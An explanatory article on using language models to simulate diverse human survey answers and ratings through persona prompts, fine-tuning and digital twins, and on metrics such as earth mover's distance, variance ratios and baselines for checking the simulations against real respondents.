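# Persona prompting, fine-tuning and character simulation as ways to get diverse judgments from language models

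## What does it mean to get diverse judgments from one language model?

Persona prompting, fine-tuning and character simulation are three methods for getting one large language model to produce the range of answers that a population would give. A judgment here means an answer to a question on which people differ, such as an opinion in a survey, a choice in an experiment or a rating of how offensive a comment is. Without these methods, the model's answers tend to vary too little. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, cites a simulation of nine European Social Survey questions in four countries in which the answers varied far less than those of the real respondents. Persona prompting adds a short description of a type of person to the prompt. Fine-tuning trains the model further on what people have answered or written. In character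 simulation, the model answers as one particular individual, whose life or opinions the prompt describes at length.

Social scientists want such judgments mainly to try out questionnaires and experiments before paying human participants. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) finds that simulated participants are already used in psychology, economics, sociology and marketing. People who build text datasets want stand-ins for raters, the workers who label texts as, say, polite or offensive. Developers also assemble panels of simulated judges to grade the output of other models. Some researchers want to train AI systems that serve people who disagree, rather than reflect one average preference. These users can tolerate different errors. For example, wrong percentages are acceptable when looking for confusing wording in a draft questionnaire, but not when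 estimating public opinion.

### How people differ on one question

Since 1978 the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, has asked whether the government should reduce income differences between rich and poor. Respondents pick a number from 1 (it should) to 7 (it should not concern itself with this). The codebook page for the question, *eqwlth*, gives the unweighted counts for each year. The research institute RAND repeated the question in a survey, and its *New Survey Data Indicates Increasing Polarization* (2014) gives the answers by party. The table shows the 2024 counts as percentages, alongside the 2014 party figures. Each row is a response distribution, the share of answers for each option.

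| Respondents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 2024 | 32 | 8 | 14 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Democrats, 2014 | 34 | 15 | 14 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Republicans, 2014 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 12 | 16 | 40 |

The parties differ, with averages of about 2.9 and 5.3. But 19 percent of Republicans chose a number on the side of government action, and 18 percent of Democrats chose one on the other side. If both parties get equal weight, the gap between their averages accounts for roughly 30 percent of the variance in these answers, and the other 70 percent is within the parties. A simulation that gave everyone their party's average answer would reproduce the gap between the parties but lose most of the disagreement.

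Longer demographic descriptions reduce this remainder but don't eliminate it. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that people with the same basic demographics agree at only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

People also give different answers when asked the same question again. Hout and Hastings (2012), in *Reliability and Stability Estimates for the GSS Core Items*, used three interviews with the same respondents, two years apart, to separate real changes of mind from noise. Noise weakens the correlation between any two interviews by the same factor, but real change accumulates, so it weakens the four-year correlation more than the two-year ones. Multiplying the two two-year correlations and dividing by the four-year one gives reliability, the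 share of the variance in answers that reflects an actual position. For example, if the two-year correlations are 0.60 and the four-year correlation is 0.54, reliability is 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.54, or 0.67. Median reliability was 0.918 for facts such as age or religion and 0.658 for attitudes. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, found that participants gave the same answer to General Social Survey questions 79.5 percent of the time when asked again after two weeks.

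Fröhling and colleagues argue that variation in survey answers is usually what a survey sets out to measure, not an artifact. That seems right for differences between people. But about a third of the variance in answers to a typical attitude question is noise, so making simulated answers as spread out as human ones means including that noise too.

### How a model turns probabilities into answers

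A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. For example, "home" is more likely than "bananas" after "Can you come", but less likely after "Can you eat". When a prompt contains the income question and stops where the number should go, the model's probabilities for "1" through "7" form a response distribution. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, so each call to the model gives one draw, and repeated calls make up a sample.

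A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives option k a raw score z_k, the probability of that option at temperature T is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

At a temperature of 1, the model samples from the probabilities it computed. Near zero, it almost always picks the most likely option, and above 1, the probabilities become more even. But temperature never changes the ranking of the options. If a model rates 4 as more likely than 7 for Republicans, no temperature will make 7 its most common answer, even if 7 is the answer real Republicans tend to give.

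How much a model's answers vary to begin with depends heavily on its training. A base model has learned only to continue text, and its continuations vary because its training text comes from many writers. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and please users, and is the kind most people use in a chat window. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It answered A in all 200 calls. On some of their tasks, the scores for the top two options differed by more than 14. Getting a 70/30 split from that gap would require a temperature near 17, but the maximum available is 2, at which the second option would appear only about once in 1,100 calls.

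Jang and colleagues also followed one openly documented model, OLMo-2, through its training. They measured error as total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to move to a different option to match the target distribution. The error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on preferences between answers and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. So base models are imperfect samplers too, and each later stage of training increased the error.

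Yet GPT-4o could state the right percentages when asked for them in a single call. Researchers can therefore get a distribution from a model in three ways: read the token probabilities, draw many answers and count them, or ask the model for percentages. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, uses token probabilities for base models and written percentages for tuned models, because written percentages were more accurate for the tuned ones. It found that instruction tuning makes models more accurate on questions where most people agree and less accurate where people split, as they do over income differences.

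In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish emulation, which means generating individual answers that add up to a distribution, from estimation, which means predicting the distribution directly. They compared three base models with their tuned counterparts on 59 economic questions. They measured error as earth mover's distance, which is how much probability must move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. All three base models were better at emulation, and the tuned models were generally better at estimation. For Qwen3-14B, the base version had the lower error at emulation (0.457 against 0.703) and the tuned version had the lower error at estimation (0.422 against 0.492). The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot check whether the pattern holds for the strongest models because their developers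 do not release base versions.

Asking a model to estimate how a population would answer takes fewer calls than simulating its members one at a time. On 100 opinion questions, Jang and colleagues got an error of 0.46 by pooling the answers of 100 personas, which took 100 calls per question, and 0.22 from one call that asked for the percentages. But an estimate doesn't provide individual respondents who can explain an answer, take a second question or sit on a panel. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) describes an intermediate method, "fast" sampling, in which a single elaborate prompt generates many simulated respondents.

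### Variety and fidelity

Answers have variety if they differ from one another, and fidelity if they differ in the way people's answers do. A fair seven-sided die would answer the income question with as much variety as possible, and it would miss the 2024 distribution by only 0.20 in total variation distance. A model that always answered 1, the most popular option, would miss by 0.68. The die looks like a much better simulator, although its rolls carry no information about anyone. Even a simulation that matches the overall shares exactly can lack fidelity. With equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, it could swap the two parties' answers without changing the totals.

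This matters because it is easy to make a model's answers more varied. Jang and colleagues reduced the error of their persona answers from 0.46 to 0.36 by varying the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. They point out that almost any added spread lowers the error when a model starts out stuck on one answer, so they also looked for a sign of fidelity. Across questions, the correlation between the simulated and the real gap between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.573 to 0.678, which is decent evidence that the changes to the prompt added more than noise.

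### The three methods on the income question

For the income question, a persona prompt might run as follows (the person is invented):

> You are a 58-year-old white woman with a high-school education. You work full time in a shop, your household income is below average, and you usually vote Republican. On a scale from 1 (the government should reduce income differences) to 7 (it should stay out of the matter), where do you stand? Reply with one number.

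Persona prompting in this form goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues' *Out of One, Many* (2022, published in a journal in 2023). They wrote a first-person backstory for each participant in several large American surveys, had GPT-3 continue it, and called the resulting virtual respondents "silicon samples". They claimed that these samples matched groups, and said explicitly that this did not imply the model was simulating a specific individual.

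The method needs only a list of attributes, ideally in the proportions of the real population. It needs no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so it works on almost any model, and it takes one short call per person and question. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) took eight attributes from each respondent's survey record (gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity) and left out any that were missing. They drew a single answer each time at a low temperature of 0.3, so nearly all the variety had to come from differences between the descriptions. Even at temperature 1, when Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times, 57 percent of the persona-question pairs returned the same answer every time. When the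 answers don't vary, two people who share a description but disagree about income differences are recorded as having the same opinion.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. A training pair for the income question could have "Republicans, United States, 2014" and the question as its input, and the seven percentages in the Republican row as its target. Training adjusts the weights to lower −Σ p_k log q_k, where p_k is the share of people who chose option k and q_k is the model's probability for it. That sum is smallest when the two distributions match, so the model learns the spread of opinion. Pairs built from single people, with a description as input and "7" as target, train the model toward the same distribution when many people share a description. A third option uses no survey answers. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested OpinionGPT, which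 was trained this way. Its makers trained a separate small add-on to one model for each of eleven groups, using posts from Reddit forums where members of that group answer questions.

This method needs the most data and requires access to the model's weights. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) trained an open-weight model on more than 12 million published group-level distributions from about 40 European countries, without interviews or training on individual records. The finished model runs on a single 32 GB graphics card or a high-memory laptop, so assembling the data and training the model take most of the resources. Imam, whose company sells a product based on the model, does not disclose the data sources or training details.

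In character simulation, the prompt contains a file on one person. For the income question, the file might include an hour of talk about a father's factory closing, a spell on food stamps and a brother-in-law who "never worked a day", but no direct statement about what the government should do, so the model has to infer the number the person would choose. Park and colleagues used an AI voice interviewer to build such files for 1,052 American adults. The interviews lasted about two hours, and the transcripts averaged 6,491 words. They also built files from the participants' survey answers, removing the questions they wanted to predict. A simulation made from a real person's data is called a digital twin, and its answers can be compared with that person's own. Researchers can invent a character without interviewing anyone, but then they have no real person's answers to check the simulation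 against.

Character simulation works through the prompt, so it doesn't need access to the model's weights. Park and colleagues ran theirs on Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model. The main expense is paying participants, who each received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments, or about $63,000 for the whole sample. Each call to the model also included the participant's whole file and at most four questions, so a long questionnaire requires sending the same transcript dozens of times. Character simulation can also be combined with fine-tuning. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, on some participants' files and answers, then had it predict other participants' answers from their files.

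## How is a simulated judgment checked against real people?

Researchers check simulated judgments by asking people and a model the same questions and measuring how much their answers differ. From roughly easiest to hardest, the tests are whether the simulation matches the average human answer, the response distribution, the spread of answers, the correlations between answers to different questions, and each individual's answer. A simulation that passes one test can still fail the next, so a claim that a model "matches people" is hard to interpret without knowing which test it passed.

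### Averages and distributions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) compared digital twins with the people they represent on 164 outcomes from 19 studies. Across these outcomes, the twins' mean answer differed from the human mean by an average of 0.352 standard deviations of the human answers. Peng and colleagues estimate that a survey of about ten people would predict the human mean about as accurately.

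But two groups can have the same average even when their answers differ. If half of a group picks 1 on the income question and the other half picks 7, the average is 4, the same as in a group where everyone picks 4. Most studies therefore compare whole response distributions. Total variation distance works when the options have no order, such as the parties in an election. It can mislead on an ordered scale, as Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues point out in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" get the same total variation distance, although the first model's answer is much closer to the respondents'.

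Earth mover's distance takes the order into account. For a question with K ordered options, simulated shares p and human shares q, it is

EMD(p, q) = Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} |(p_1 + … + p_k) − (q_1 + … + q_k)|.

Each term compares the shares of answers at or below option k. The difference is the amount of probability that has to cross between option k and option k+1, so the sum counts every unit of probability once for each step it moves. The largest possible value is K − 1, when all the simulated answers are at one end of the scale and all the human answers are at the other. Santurkar and colleagues turn the distance into a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1:

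s = 1 − EMD / (K − 1).

They leave refusals out of this score and compare refusal rates separately.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) applies the same score to raters. In one example, four men and four women rated a Reddit comment from A (not offensive at all) to E (very offensive). The comment used swear words about laws on what women can do with their bodies. Two men chose B and two chose C. Two women chose A, one chose C and one chose E. Scoring A to E as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 gives both groups an average of 0.375, but the men nearly agreed and the women were split.

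Occhipinti and colleagues had Llama 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rate the comment once as a man and once as a woman. Its probabilities for options A to E were 0.12, 0.46, 0.28, 0.13 and 0.01 as a man, and 0.84, 0.13, 0.02, 0.01 and 0 as a woman. The table shows the running totals from A to E, which the formula requires.

| | A | A–B | A–C | A–D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
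| Model, man profile | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.99 | |
| Difference | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | |
| Model, woman profile | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | |
| Difference | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 1.30 |

For the man profile, s = 1 − 0.35/4 = 0.9125, or 0.91. For the woman profile, s = 1 − 1.30/4 = 0.675. Occhipinti and colleagues report 0.67 because they used unrounded probabilities.

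The model's score of 0.67 as a woman is worse than a uniform guess, which would put 0.2 on every option and score 0.85 for the women (and 0.775 for the men). The model's answer as a man would also have matched the women better, at 0.80. Each group has only four raters, so some difference between them is expected by chance. If men and women didn't differ at all, and each group were a random draw of four from a large population with ratings distributed like those of all eight raters combined, the two groups would score only about 0.79 against each other on average. The real men and women score 0.75, so this one comment is weak evidence that the sexes differ, let alone that a profile works.

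Occhipinti and colleagues average over thousands of texts, which reduces much of the noise. But spread-out predictions still tend to score better against spread-out ratings, whether or not the model reflects the group's judgments. The researchers therefore repeat their comparisons with mode accuracy, the share of cases in which the model's most likely option is also the group's most common one.

On the income question, even the Democrats and Republicans in the 2014 survey score about 0.60 against each other, and choosing uniformly at random among the seven answers scores about 0.90 against the 2024 responses. Santurkar and colleagues compare the gap between models and the public with gaps between human groups. On most topics, the models they tested were about as far from the American public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

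### Spread, and how answers go together

The usual measure of spread divides the variance (or standard deviation) of the simulated answers by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 indicates variance compression. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three models predict how 340 General Social Survey respondents answered two questions about vaccines, using six attributes such as age and party. On whether vaccines are safe, GPT-5.4-mini had a variance ratio of 0.26, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were too spread out, with a ratio of 1.64. Gemini 3 Flash had a ratio of 0.91, even though it predicted the same answer for 63 percent of the respondents and a neutral answer for only 1 percent, when 26 percent had chosen neutral.

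A ratio below 1 isn't always caused by the language model. Huang and Lee also fitted an ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ordered answers, to the same six attributes. Its predictions had a ratio of 0.71 because it too gives people with the same description the same answer.

An option that no simulated respondent picks is another sign of too little spread. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, looked for such options in tick-all-that-apply questions. The simulated panels had up to 500 members, each with four demographic attributes. In 66 of 128 model-option pairs, no member ticked the option. In two of the five models, no simulated American had visited an emergency room, compared with 22 percent of real respondents. This check needs no human data, and it catches failures that an average error can hide,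 because missing a rare option entirely adds little to the average.

Each of these tests covers only one question at a time. Suppose half of a population supports a higher minimum wage, half supports lower taxes, and almost nobody supports both. A simulation can match both percentages but assign the two opinions independently, so that a quarter of its respondents support both policies.

Williams and colleagues test whether simulated answers to different questions are correlated in the same way as people's answers. They take the average answers of ten demographic groups to 193 questions and correlate every pair of questions across the groups. They then do the same with the simulated answers and compare the two tables of correlations. The correlation between the tables shows whether the same pairs of questions go together, and the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared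 difference) shows how closely the strength of those links matches the human data. Neither persona prompting nor fine-tuning fully reproduced the human pattern. However, each correlation between two questions is calculated from only ten data points, one per group, and describes how groups differ, not how opinions combine within one person.

Park and colleagues have each person's answers, so they can measure how answers to different questions correlate across people. Among their participants, the average absolute correlation between two questions was 0.12, and the single dimension that best summarizes the answers accounted for 14 percent of their variance. Simulated people whose answers are more strongly correlated than this are too consistent. But noise can also weaken correlations, which makes a simulation look more human. Among the prompted simulations, those built from short self-written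 descriptions had the weakest correlations between questions. Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, because these simulations were also the least accurate about individuals.

### Matching the individual

The strictest test compares each simulated answer with the answer of the person it stands for. The simplest score is the share of exact matches. For ordered scales, Peng and colleagues divide the distance between the two answers by the range of the scale and subtract the result from one. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the simulated answer is 6, the score is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also calculate the correlation across people, which is high when people with higher simulated answers also gave higher real answers.

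Simulated answers can have high accuracy but correlate weakly with people's real answers. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who answer 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both and predicting 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second prediction captures the difference between the two people. On one of their questions, about feeling a lack of control, replacing a demographic description with the person's full file raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

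Huang and Lee use quadratic-weighted kappa, which depends on both the size of the errors and the spread of the answers. For simulated answers x and real answers y,

κ = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of x + variance of y + squared difference between their averages).

The denominator is the squared error expected if the simulated answers were assigned to respondents at random. A kappa of 0 is therefore no better than random assignment, and 1 is perfect agreement. However, kappa can also rise when the simulated answers become more spread out, because that increases the denominator. Huang and Lee made 24 comparisons between prompts, and kappa rose in 23 of them. In 8 of those 23, the squared error also rose. One of the eight was a switch to formal, survey-style prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also moved the model's overall distribution of answers further from the real one.

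Some studies instead correlate one person's real answers to many questions with that person's simulated answers. This tends to give much higher correlations. In the invented example below, two people rate their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | Teachers deserve respect | Taxes are too high | Littering is fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, real | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Ana, simulated | 6 | 4 | 1 |
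| Ben, real | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Ben, simulated | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Suppose Ana's simulated answers are always one point too low and Ben's are always one point too high. For each of them, the correlation between real and simulated answers across questions is 1. But the simulation places Ana below Ben on every statement when she is really above him, so the correlation across the two people is −1. Nearly everyone respects teachers and dislikes litter, so a model that has learned which statements are popular can get a high correlation across questions for almost anyone, without any information about that person.

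Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20 across people. They note that an earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported a much higher correlation, but measured it across questions. For most purposes, the correlation across people is the relevant one, because social scientists usually want to know who is more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product.

A twin can also be fairly accurate just because the underlying model gives plausible answers for anyone. Peng and colleagues test for individuation by checking whether a twin's answers are closer to its human counterpart's than to those the model gives when the prompt doesn't describe a person. If they aren't, the personal file has made too little difference.

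### What to compare a score with

Random guessing is the weakest baseline for judging a simulation's accuracy. On the 150 General Social Survey questions that Park and colleagues used, it matches 35 percent of participants' answers. Always giving the sample's most common answer matches 59.3 percent, close to the 60.4 percent that their demographic simulation matched. Someone without access to the sample could use the most common answers from the public 2022 survey and match 56.3 percent, on the 132 questions that allow this comparison.

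Always giving the most common answer matches a group's distribution of answers much worse than a uniform guess does, as on the income question. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found that its total variation distance from the distributions of various groups was 0.71, compared with 0.36 for a uniform guess.

Comparing a persona prompt with a prompt that has no persona shows how much the persona contributes. On Peng and colleagues' accuracy score, random answers got 0.629, the model with no description got 0.734, a demographic description got 0.746 and the full file got 0.748. The full file therefore added only 0.014 to the score the model got with no description. Doudkin, who works at the company Minds AI Labs, ran a similar check on population percentages. A single query that asked the model for the percentages directly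 was off by 6.27 points on average, while panels of simulated respondents were off by 12.39, and the query was more accurate in all nine comparisons. A close match to published percentages is therefore poor evidence that a panel simulates individuals, since a model can match them without simulated individuals.

An ordinary statistical model can show how well the attributes in a persona prompt predict people's answers. Huang and Lee's ordered logit had a higher kappa than the language models in four of six comparisons, and in the other two the difference was within the margin of error. The logit had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers to the same two questions. Still, the six attributes clearly allowed better predictions than the language models made.

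When a model simulates a distribution of answers, a second human sample gives a realistic target. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, resampled the human respondents and measured the earth mover's distance between the new sample and the original. It averaged 0.031, compared with 0.178 for a uniform guess. Their best persona prompt, used with Llama-3-70B, reached 0.138, which closes 27 percent of the gap between the uniform guess and the second human sample. Six of their sixteen combinations of prompt and model did worse than the uniform guess, although Suh and colleagues call it an upper bound on the distance.

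For individuals, the usual target is test-retest agreement, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again. Many studies divide a simulation's accuracy by this rate, which makes weak methods look better than they are. Suppose that people repeat their own answers 80 percent of the time, that always guessing the most common answer is right 60 percent of the time, and that a simulation is right 64 percent of the time. The simulation's "relative accuracy" is 64/80, or 80 percent, but guessing the most common answer scores 60/80, or 75 percent. The simulation closes only (64 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 20 percent, of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency.

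According to Peng and colleagues, Park and colleagues reported a relative accuracy of 85 percent in the earlier version of their study, and the figure was 88 percent in the study that introduced the Twin-2K-500 dataset of digital twins. Using the figures in the current version of Park and colleagues' study, always giving the most common answer would get a relative accuracy of 59.3/79.5, or 75 percent.

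A simulation's accuracy can exceed a person's test-retest agreement. If someone randomly answers a question yes 80 percent of the time and no 20 percent of the time, two of their answers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68, but a simulation that always predicts yes is right 80 percent of the time.

### How the readout changes the score

How closely a model appears to match real people can depend on whether researchers read its option probabilities, count repeated answers or ask it for percentages. When Meister and colleagues steered GPT-4 toward particular groups, its total variation distance from the groups' real answers was 0.550 with option probabilities, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers in a row, and 0.229 when it stated percentages. A uniform guess scored 0.363, so GPT-4 was worse than guessing with the first method and clearly better with the other two. Writing out 30 answers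 also has built-in error, because even 30 draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average.

*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting survey answers from a language model, using four political surveys, ten open-weight models and 32 million simulated answers. Forcing the model to choose one of the valid options predicted individual answers best overall. For groups, the best method was to have the model state a probability for each option for each respondent, then average these probabilities over the group. Letting the model reason before answering did not reliably help.

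Option probabilities did badly on both counts, and they were sensitive to how the options were presented. Ahnert and colleagues reversed the order of the options and replaced their text with letters, then measured agreement between the resulting answers on a scale where 1 is perfect. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 with option probabilities and 0.74 with a forced choice. All of these models were instruction-tuned, so the result is not evidence against reading option probabilities from base models.

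A persona's stated probabilities may not match the choices it would make. Doudkin points out that a persona reporting probabilities of 70, 20, 5 and 5 percent might still pick the first option every time. On two American questionnaires, asking personas for probabilities instead of having them tick answers cut the error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points. But on a German question that allowed at most two choices, the stated probabilities of two models added up to 620 and 760 percent, compared with 192 percent among people, and the error grew by 10 and 20 points.

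### The human data

Most survey comparisons use one of three sources. The General Social Survey, run by NORC at the University of Chicago, publishes each respondent's answers and attributes, so researchers can use it for all five tests.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes the American Trends Panel as a nationally representative panel of randomly selected American adults. In a February 2026 survey, 5,119 of the 5,854 panelists sampled responded. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 of the panel's polls. It contains 1,498 questions with response distributions for 60 demographic groups. Later studies often use a subset of about 500 contentious questions, which is a harder test than a random selection because the groups disagree more on them.

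In the World Values Survey, people in many countries answer questions about their social, political and religious values. A new wave runs every five to ten years. The topics stay broadly the same, so researchers can compare answers across countries and years.

AI-written answers can also get into the human data. Pew Research Center estimates that someone with five bot accounts on opt-in survey sites could make $30,000 a month. Its own panelists have one account each and take fewer than two surveys a month, so someone using a bot there could earn about $22.

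To check simulated raters, researchers need datasets that keep each person's label and profile instead of only the majority verdict. DICES contains ratings of how safe chatbot conversations are, on a three-way scale. D3CODE has ratings of offensive language from people in 21 countries, along with measures of their moral values. POPQUORN includes ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite workplace emails are. The DEMO dataset pools five collections, including POPQUORN and part of DICES, and standardizes the categories for raters' gender, age, race and education. Occhipinti and colleagues used three of its tasks, with 43,402 judgments from 971 raters, which is still only about six judgments per text before the raters are divided into groups.

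### Leakage and resemblance

Much of this material is public, so models may have seen it in training. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses "leakage" for any route by which a model gets information it shouldn't have during a test, and "contamination" for when the test itself is in the training data. Personality questionnaires are one example of contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four questionnaires and found that models could recall the items of well-known ones, apply their scoring rules, and adjust answers to reach a target score.

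Asking a model to recite published results is a weak test of whether it has memorized them. The models in Doudkin's study declined to do so, but their answers could still have drawn on partly memorized figures. Doudkin therefore also calculated percentages for three narrow demographic groups that no published table covers. Neither the simulated panel nor the direct query came closer to these percentages than the national figures did. Ahnert and colleagues included the 2025 German election, which took place after most of their models' training data was collected.

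Simulated judgments can also be checked with new experiments. Peng and colleagues' twins showed a strong default effect (a tendency to stay with the preselected option) in a classic experiment, but didn't reproduce the effect in a newly designed one. This is only one pair of experiments, but the results fit the possibility that the twins' success came from published results.

Leakage of published tables mainly weakens the easier tests, which compare averages or distributions. A model that remembers the national percentages can match these, but the percentages don't reveal which respondent gave which answer. Digital twins have a separate problem, because a person's file may already contain the answer. Even after Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, participants had stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions during it.

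Some studies don't compare simulated answers with real people's. *Polypersona* (Dash, Karri and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned small models to write survey responses and scored them with BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares texts by numerical representations of their words. The dataset consists of 3,568 simulated responses from 433 personas, so a high score means the text resembles other simulated text. Even with human reference texts, these scores would be a poor test of opinion, because opposite answers such as "I strongly support this policy" and "I strongly oppose this policy" can differ by only one word.

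## Do persona prompts bring survey answers closer to those of real groups?

Persona prompts often bring a model's distribution of answers closer to a population's, especially on questions that divide people. Listing demographic attributes in the persona sometimes doesn't make the answers any more accurate. Including a few of the respondent's own values tends to help more.

### Choices in writing a persona

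Personas range from one attribute ("You are male") to the 31 that *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) took from the European Social Survey. Most are demographic, because nearly every survey records age, sex and education. More attributes don't always help. Fröhling and colleagues cite experiments on tasks with a correct answer, in which irrelevant details such as a name or a favorite color cut performance by up to 30 percentage points. They also cite a 2023 study in which three of a person's past opinions, chosen as the closest to the target question, predicted answers about as well as demographics, ideology and 16 randomly chosen opinions combined.

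Researchers also have to decide how to present the attributes. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed 47 earlier papers and found three common formats. The prompt can assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask the model to think of such a person, or present a short interview in which the persona has already answered questions about gender and race. Early studies by Argyle and colleagues and by Santurkar and colleagues used the interview format. The attributes can appear as plain descriptions, as labeled categories ("a person of gender female"), or only indirectly through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia".

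Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations on 100 OpinionQA questions, using five instruction-tuned models and eight groups defined by race and gender. For their best model, OLMo-2-7B, the average earth mover's distance was 0.14 with the direct and third-person formats and 0.12 with the interview format, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Surnames scored 0.14 in every format. Lutz and colleagues recommend surnames mainly because they made the personas' written self-descriptions less stereotyped, but surnames had no advantage for this model's survey answers.

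Results varied much more between models than between formats. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B scored worse than random answers. In 88 percent of cases, Llama put more than 99.9 percent of its probability on a single option. It was good at identifying a group's majority opinion, so its poor score came largely from the use of token probabilities to measure opinions, a method that often fails with instruction-tuned models.

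Finally, researchers have to combine the personas' answers into a simulated population. The simplest way is to have each persona pick one option and count the picks. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (Lee, Perelli and colleagues, 2026) compared this with having each persona state a percentage for every option and averaging the percentages. Stated percentages were more accurate with 30, 50 and 100 personas per group, and using more than 30 added little. When the personas picked single options, they often converged on one answer and left others with no votes. Averaging percentages loses some of what makes a simulated respondent useful, though, because a persona that reports 60 percent for one option and 40 percent for another is estimating how people like it would answer more than it is emulating one of them.

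### A matched test with demographic personas

Taday Morocho and colleagues tested whether a demographic persona brings a model's answers closer to those of real respondents. They used 31 World Values Survey questions on subjects such as immigration, religion and trust in institutions, and the records of 2,596 American respondents. Two open-weight models answered each question once with a persona built from the respondent's eight attributes and once with no persona. The table shows the percentage of simulated answers that exactly matched the respondent's own.

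| Respondents | Llama-2-13B, no persona | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no persona | Qwen3-4B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.0 | 36.6 | 39.1 | 39.8 |
| Lower education | 32.9 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Higher education | 38.4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Low income | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
| Medium income | 37.9 | 36.7 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Black | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| White | 38.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
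| Never had a job | 39.2 | 30.6 | 38.1 | 35.6 |

Llama and Qwen both beat random guessing, which matches 27.3 percent of answers, but adding the persona made no statistically significant difference overall in either model. On a second score, which gives partial credit for near misses, Llama fell from 0.621 to 0.612 with the persona and Qwen stayed at 0.627.

Personas barely changed the results on most questions but changed them a lot on a few. On confidence in the United Nations, for example, personas increased exact matches for both Qwen and Llama, but improved the partial-credit score only for Qwen. Llama's extra matches apparently came with larger errors on the answers it still got wrong.

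In both models, personas brought answers closer to those of respondents with little education or a low income, but had little effect or made the match slightly worse for highly educated respondents. This would make sense if the models' answers without a persona already resemble those of educated, better-off people. Even with personas, the models still matched white respondents' answers about 3 to 4 percentage points more often than Black respondents' answers.

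These subgroup results are weak evidence, however. The lower-education group has only 45 people, and only six of the 184 subgroup comparisons are significant at the 10 percent level. Chance alone would produce about 18 if the comparisons were independent. Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that personas often make answers significantly worse and shift errors between groups, but a safer conclusion is that these eight attributes made little difference in either direction.

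Some features of the test could also hide a benefit from personas. Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. Neither prompt template names the country, and none of the eight attributes is political, although many of the questions are. Most importantly, exact matching rewards a model for giving everyone a popular answer, which is roughly what a model without a persona does at a temperature of 0.3. A persona could therefore improve the response distribution without raising this score.

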